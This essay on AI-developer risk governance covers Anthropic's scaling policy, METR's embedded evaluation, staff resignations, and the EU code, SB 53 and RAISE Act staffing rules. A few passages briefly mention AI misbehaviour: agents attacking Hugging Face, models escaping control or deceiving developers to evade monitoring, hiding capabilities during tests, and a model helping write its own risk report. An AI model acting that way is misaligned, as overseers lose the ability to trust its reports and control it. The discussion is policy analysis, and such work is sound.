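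The policy's audit would not find this problem because it is to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". About once a year, an outside firm is to check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Outside reviewers of the risk reports are supposed to judge the substance, but Anthropic must obtain a full review only if both it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report has significant redactions. Anthropic has sought reviews when it was not required to.

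METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about how close Anthropic's models were to a threshold. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Under the policy, the officer and the chief executive decide such questions, and outsiders can publish their disagreement but can't overrule the decision.

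### Embedded evaluators and their independence

METR had much better access for its November work. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, citing the example of supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In October the company gave six METR staff desks, hardware and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, according to the Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis but can still remove confidential information.

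In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, and could even be a safety reason, but readers have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see.

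In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against relying on METR as a check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that some of those people have desks in the building where it works. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. METR's criticisms suggest that the ties have not silenced it, but unlike a bank supervisor, it can't impose penalties.

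### Three people who left

Mrinank Sharma resigned on February 9, 2026, two weeks before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In his resignation letter, which he republished as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues' sincerity and willingness to make difficult decisions. He also wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organization. He said people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

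Sharma did not describe any breach of the policy or mention the coming rewrite. He had several reasons for leaving, including a wish to write and perhaps study poetry, and he was worried about the state of the world in general. So his letter is evidence of pressure inside Anthropic, but not of what anyone did because of it. In a footnote, he said he had discussed the pressure in more detail in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability inside the company, but that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. A former employee may therefore be free to criticize Anthropic on safety but unable to share the evidence.

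Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to put too little effort into safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. His move gives METR someone who knows how Anthropic works, much as a bank gains by hiring a former examiner, but it also adds to the ties that worry Gyges.

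Jacob Coxon, whose departure drew the most attention, was not on the safety staff. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge and ability. He resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that his resignation letter got more than 100 million views on X within days, and credits it with bringing together three senators who had been far apart on AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act urgently. Coxon was due to testify on October 5 before the New York City Council, alongside representatives of large AI companies, as it considered a package of AI safety bills. The council's speaker,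 Julie Menin, had asked for whistleblowers to come forward, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Amodei responded in a television interview with Anderson Cooper that Coxon had not mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic, but Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Nate Soares, a longtime critic of AI developers, describes the exchange in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He also says that Amodei avoided saying directly whether AI could kill everyone, and came closest by saying that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

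Coxon's case is a reason not to rely too much on job titles. He was an engineer whose work made models more capable, yet he objected more loudly than most safety specialists have, while some people with safety backgrounds run the company he left. His protest reached lawmakers only after he resigned, which left Anthropic with one fewer employee who might have used its reporting process.

### When safety and the frontier conflict

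Amodei lists decisions that cost Anthropic money, including adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying its Mythos model, supporting a California AI safety law when such laws were unpopular, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Many of them have nothing to do with the Responsible Scaling Policy. They show that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for safety, but not whether they would give up a leading position in the field.

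Under the current policy, Anthropic would give up more than that in two situations. If it has a dangerously capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has good safeguards, Anthropic will match them, even if that means a delay. Keeping the second promise could mean losing its position. However, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case people worry about most. In that case, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

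Anthropic's leaders could defend this as consistent. If a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer, then stopping and letting a careless one take the lead would make a catastrophe more likely. The argument depends on Anthropic being substantially more careful than its rivals, and on those rivals copying its precautions more than its speed. Both are hard to measure, and the people making the judgment have strong personal and financial reasons to believe both are true. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than the others could reason the same way, and then none would stop. Soares accepts that the moral question is hard, but says anyone who builds such a technology on these grounds has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

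I would not conclude that the founders' concern for safety is insincere.

The risk officers in Pernell's study had come to consider larger risks acceptable if the return was high enough. Anthropic's leaders may likewise consider a dangerous model acceptable if a worse developer would otherwise build it. Someone with that belief can enforce a safety rule conscientiously for years, because most of its requirements never threaten the company's position. When a requirement does threaten it, the same belief gives them a safety reason to change the rule.

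Commercial pressure on that judgment is growing. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and its deals for computing power totaled $500 billion, according to Calvin's list. A long pause would now hurt many people besides the founders, including investors who never shared the founders' views on safety. The Trust and the board could still insist on a pause, but the policy requires their vote on a risk report only when the company relies heavily on comparisons with its rivals.

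## Risk and compliance staff called for by AI laws

Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI a Preparedness team, before any law required an AI developer to have such staff. Since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, and some of these rules affect staffing. There is little sign so far that they have led developers to hire specialists they would otherwise have done without. The rules mostly require a developer to decide who is responsible for a risk, and it can choose someone it already employs. They might still lead to more hiring, as American civil rights law eventually multiplied the number of personnel managers.

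| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Legal duties since August 2, 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Duties on staff | Assign four responsibilities for risk, with enough resources | Describe internal governance in a published policy | The same, and name three contacts |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
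| Employees who report risks | General EU whistleblower law, with non-retaliation as an example of good practice | Specific protection for staff who handle severe risks | No protection in the act itself |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's chapter on safety and security. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they expected the extra duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

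A developer that signs the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must assign four responsibilities. The code also describes a model arrangement, and a developer that follows it counts as having met the requirement:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
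| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
| Assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team |

The third row's ban on combining jobs is the part most likely to create a new post. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan would not seem to qualify as the monitoring executive, because he was also chief science officer. An OpenAI executive in charge of both safety and research would have the same problem. But either company could assign the monitoring to someone else, or argue that its own arrangement suits it equally well.

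The ban also applies only to an executive's current duties. A developer could meet the requirement by moving a senior researcher into the risk post and taking away their research duties, without bringing in anyone from another profession.

Some of the code's less noticeable requirements may matter more to the person hired. The developer must provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for risk work. It must also keep track of its key decisions on risk. For each model, it must send a report explaining how it decided to go ahead to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. An official could then ask whether the risk executive objected to a release. At the Bureau of Reclamation, environmental staff gained influence partly because a judge might read what they wrote.

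Developers could reasonably be unsure what the staffing rules require. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which focuses on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarifying. It also includes a detailed checklist.

The AI Office has also only just begun to enforce the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year before August 2026 as a grace period. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when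 enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit.

### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, does not require developers to appoint a risk officer, an auditor or a committee.

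SB 53 makes a developer's own policy legally binding, since the state can seek a fine if the developer breaks it. But the fine is small: for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $300 million. The developer also writes the policy itself, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If it changes the policy materially, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

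The law does more for specialists who already have jobs. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths from a model that escapes control, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

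Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't see it. A specialist with no power over a release can therefore at least get a warning to the board.

But outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list of people employees may safely tell. Even if OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak over his contact with METR, as he says, this part of the law probably wouldn't protect him, though other laws might. This part also wouldn't normally cover someone like Jacob Coxon, who wasn't on Anthropic's safety staff.

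New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026 after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The revision lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that, unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections.

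The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to name a main contact and two substitutes to answer officials' questions, which is the closest it comes to a staffing requirement. A company lawyer could do this. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so they will need people who can investigate quickly. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will run the system at developers' expense. The department can issue regulations, so it may later require more.

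Under either law, only the state can sue a developer for breaking its own safety policy. The Bureau of Reclamation and American employers faced a far greater risk of lawsuits, because environmental groups could sue the Bureau and employees could sue their employers. In California, a safety specialist can sue over retaliation, but private parties outside the company can't sue it for skipping a test.

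Under the European code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is not retaliating against employees who inform the authorities. The drafters thought existing legal protection had gaps and recommended a dedicated reporting channel. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

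### Separate operating, risk and audit functions

The code's division of responsibility resembles the Three Lines Model, which many listed companies use, especially in finance. Managers who make and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk staff in the second line help those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board, and they have no operational role themselves.

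Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that AI developers set up this third line. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), he stresses that internal audit must be independent of senior management. Such a function is more than a team of employees checking a model, which people sometimes also call an internal audit.

Suppose a research team trains a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers have to keep that danger within the company's limits, and the risk staff ask whether the tests for it were hard enough. An internal auditor would look at how the two groups work together. The auditor might find that researchers usually deliver their test results the evening before a launch, which leaves the risk staff no time to question the results. The auditor would then tell the directors.

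Without an audit team, directors learn about such problems mostly from the executives who caused them. Schuett argues that an audit team would give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and could also receive whistleblowers' reports. He cites research that associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This research offers only moderate support, because well-run companies may simply have better auditors and because dangerous AI capabilities are harder to recognize than false invoices.

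Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognize a bad practice. The last problem may be the hardest for AI developers. An auditor with little technical knowledge can confirm that a test took place but not that it measured the right thing, so the means-ends gap would remain. Banks that the law forced to set up board risk committees did not become less risky, which is another reason for caution.

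### Risk posts at five developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 developers' published safety policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each policy on 65 criteria. It appeared in December 2025, before the Commission could enforce its rules, so it gives a rough baseline for judging what the laws change.

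| Developer | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee | Procedure for release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | At least 50% |

The scores measure what a company's policy commits it to, which can differ from its actual staffing. OpenAI scored 0% for an executive risk officer in the same month it advertised for a head of Preparedness, a post its policy doesn't mention. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may also have risk staff whom their policies leave out. But a company can more easily abolish a post that its policy never promised.

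Even Anthropic lost points because its policy didn't make clear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions or challenges decisions made by others. Under the Three Lines Model, different people should do those two jobs. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, the best result for any advisory committee. Internal audit was much rarer. Seven of the 12 policies scored 0% for it, Anthropic's scored 25%, and Microsoft's scored highest, at 50%.

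OpenAI's heads of Preparedness and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers came mostly from AI research. They knew far more about the models than a banker would have, but unlike Tilcsik's statisticians, they weren't newcomers from another profession.

Anthropic's officer approves releases, while OpenAI's specialists can only advise. For the other three companies, the assessment covers when a release might stop in more detail than who could stop it. Meta committed to halting development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the commitment might not cover a model whose dangers were already available elsewhere. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues found that across the industry it was often unclear who made the final decision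 or held a veto.

G42, one of the less famous developers, based in Abu Dhabi, had the most formal arrangement: a governance board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. It scored 90% for a management risk committee. Other developers could copy this board fairly cheaply, some without hiring anybody, since a large company usually has a general counsel already.

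### Whether the laws have led to hiring

OpenAI doesn't seem to be building a separate risk function because of the European code. In late July 2026, just before enforcement began, it described how its practices align with the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). That same month it merged safety with research and, according to the Financial Times, split up the Preparedness team. OpenAI may still have given the monitoring to an executive outside research, and the code allows other arrangements. But if it had expected the AI Office to insist on strict separation, it would probably have reorganized differently.

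It is early to judge the laws by their effect on hiring. American employers mostly ignored civil rights law for several years after 1964 and hired specialists only when enforcement grew while the requirements stayed vague. The European rules could also combine vague requirements with serious enforcement, because the code often requires whatever is "appropriate" and the fines are large enough to worry a developer. Companies may start to hire if the AI Office asks them questions they can't answer. SB 53 seems less likely to have this effect, because its fines are low and few people can enforce it.

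SB 53 could also weaken safety policies, because it makes California developers liable for breaking their own. In February 2026, less than two months after that liability began, Anthropic removed its commitment to stop regardless of what its competitors did. The timing suggests the law may have played a part, but Anthropic gave its rivals' behavior as the reason, and a $1 million fine would hardly matter to a company of its size. Stelling and colleagues had also found developers weakening commitments without clear justification before the law took effect.

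For now, the laws may create more new specialists in government than in companies. The European drafters urged the AI Office to recruit as aggressively as Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If some of these officials later move to developers, they will bring years of experience in asking companies for evidence, which hardly anyone in the industry has today. At banks, hiring former regulators was associated with lower risk.

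### Methods from finance and aviation

A risk manager hired from a bank or an airline would bring knowledge drawn largely from failures that happened often enough to study. An airline can count engine faults over millions of flights, and a bank can count defaults over decades of loans. Nobody has a comparable record of people using AI to make biological weapons, and an AI developer can't responsibly wait for one to build up.

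Stelling and colleagues give further reasons why older methods may not suit AI. AI capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before the developer has suitable safeguards. Unlike an aircraft engine, a model might also hide its capabilities during a test. Pressure to be first could be unusually strong because so many people expect AI to transform the economy.

This objection applies most strongly to putting exact numbers on risk. The code allows developers to estimate a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or to describe it as "moderate" or "critical". A former banker might prefer the numbers because they look more rigorous, even if they are mostly guesses. Banks' estimates of loss on new derivatives had the same weakness.

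The objection is weaker when applied to how older industries organize people. An aviation specialist doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask who can cancel a launch, or whether junior staff can report a problem without going through their manager. The policies' scores are consistent with this. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to borrow governance practices from other industries but still have to invent some of the risk analysis.

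Outsiders might also ask useful questions that the industry avoids. All 12 policies scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A nuclear engineer would find this strange and could insist that the company write down a limit before it sees the test results, even if the engineer couldn't say what the limit should be. Outsiders would probably be most useful working alongside AI researchers, who can tell them when a familiar method no longer works.

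### Paperwork without new staff

At the budget agency Tilcsik studied, the incumbents hired statisticians because they couldn't calculate the formula's figures themselves. AI developers may not need new staff for this kind of reason, because they already employ people who can test models and lawyers who can describe the tests. They can also start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR wrote from the point of view of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the European code. It includes a section on who is responsible for risk. Davis Polk advises companies to reuse the procedures they set up for SB 53 when they prepare for New York's law.

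AI systems could do much of the remaining writing. A developer could give a model its test results and an old report and ask for a new one, and a few employees could correct the draft. This might be a sensible way to save specialists' time for the tests. But outsiders could then no longer judge how many people worked on safety from the growing number of compliance documents. And if the model under assessment helped write the report, readers would have another reason to worry, because hidden misbehavior is one of the risks the report is supposed to cover.

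The European code also requires work other than writing. A developer has to keep the report on its most capable models up to date, usually at least every six months, and give the AI Office random samples from its tests. It also has to investigate serious incidents, in some cases within two days. Current staff can do all this, but it takes them away from other work, so a developer that releases models often may eventually need more people.

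The laws can help even if risk and compliance staff do not come from another profession. At the American workplaces Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied, diversity committees made up mostly of existing employees did about as well as full-time specialists. By analogy, an AI developer might benefit from making a current executive answerable for risk, provided the executive has time for the job and is free to disagree with the head of research. The European code comes closest to requiring this.
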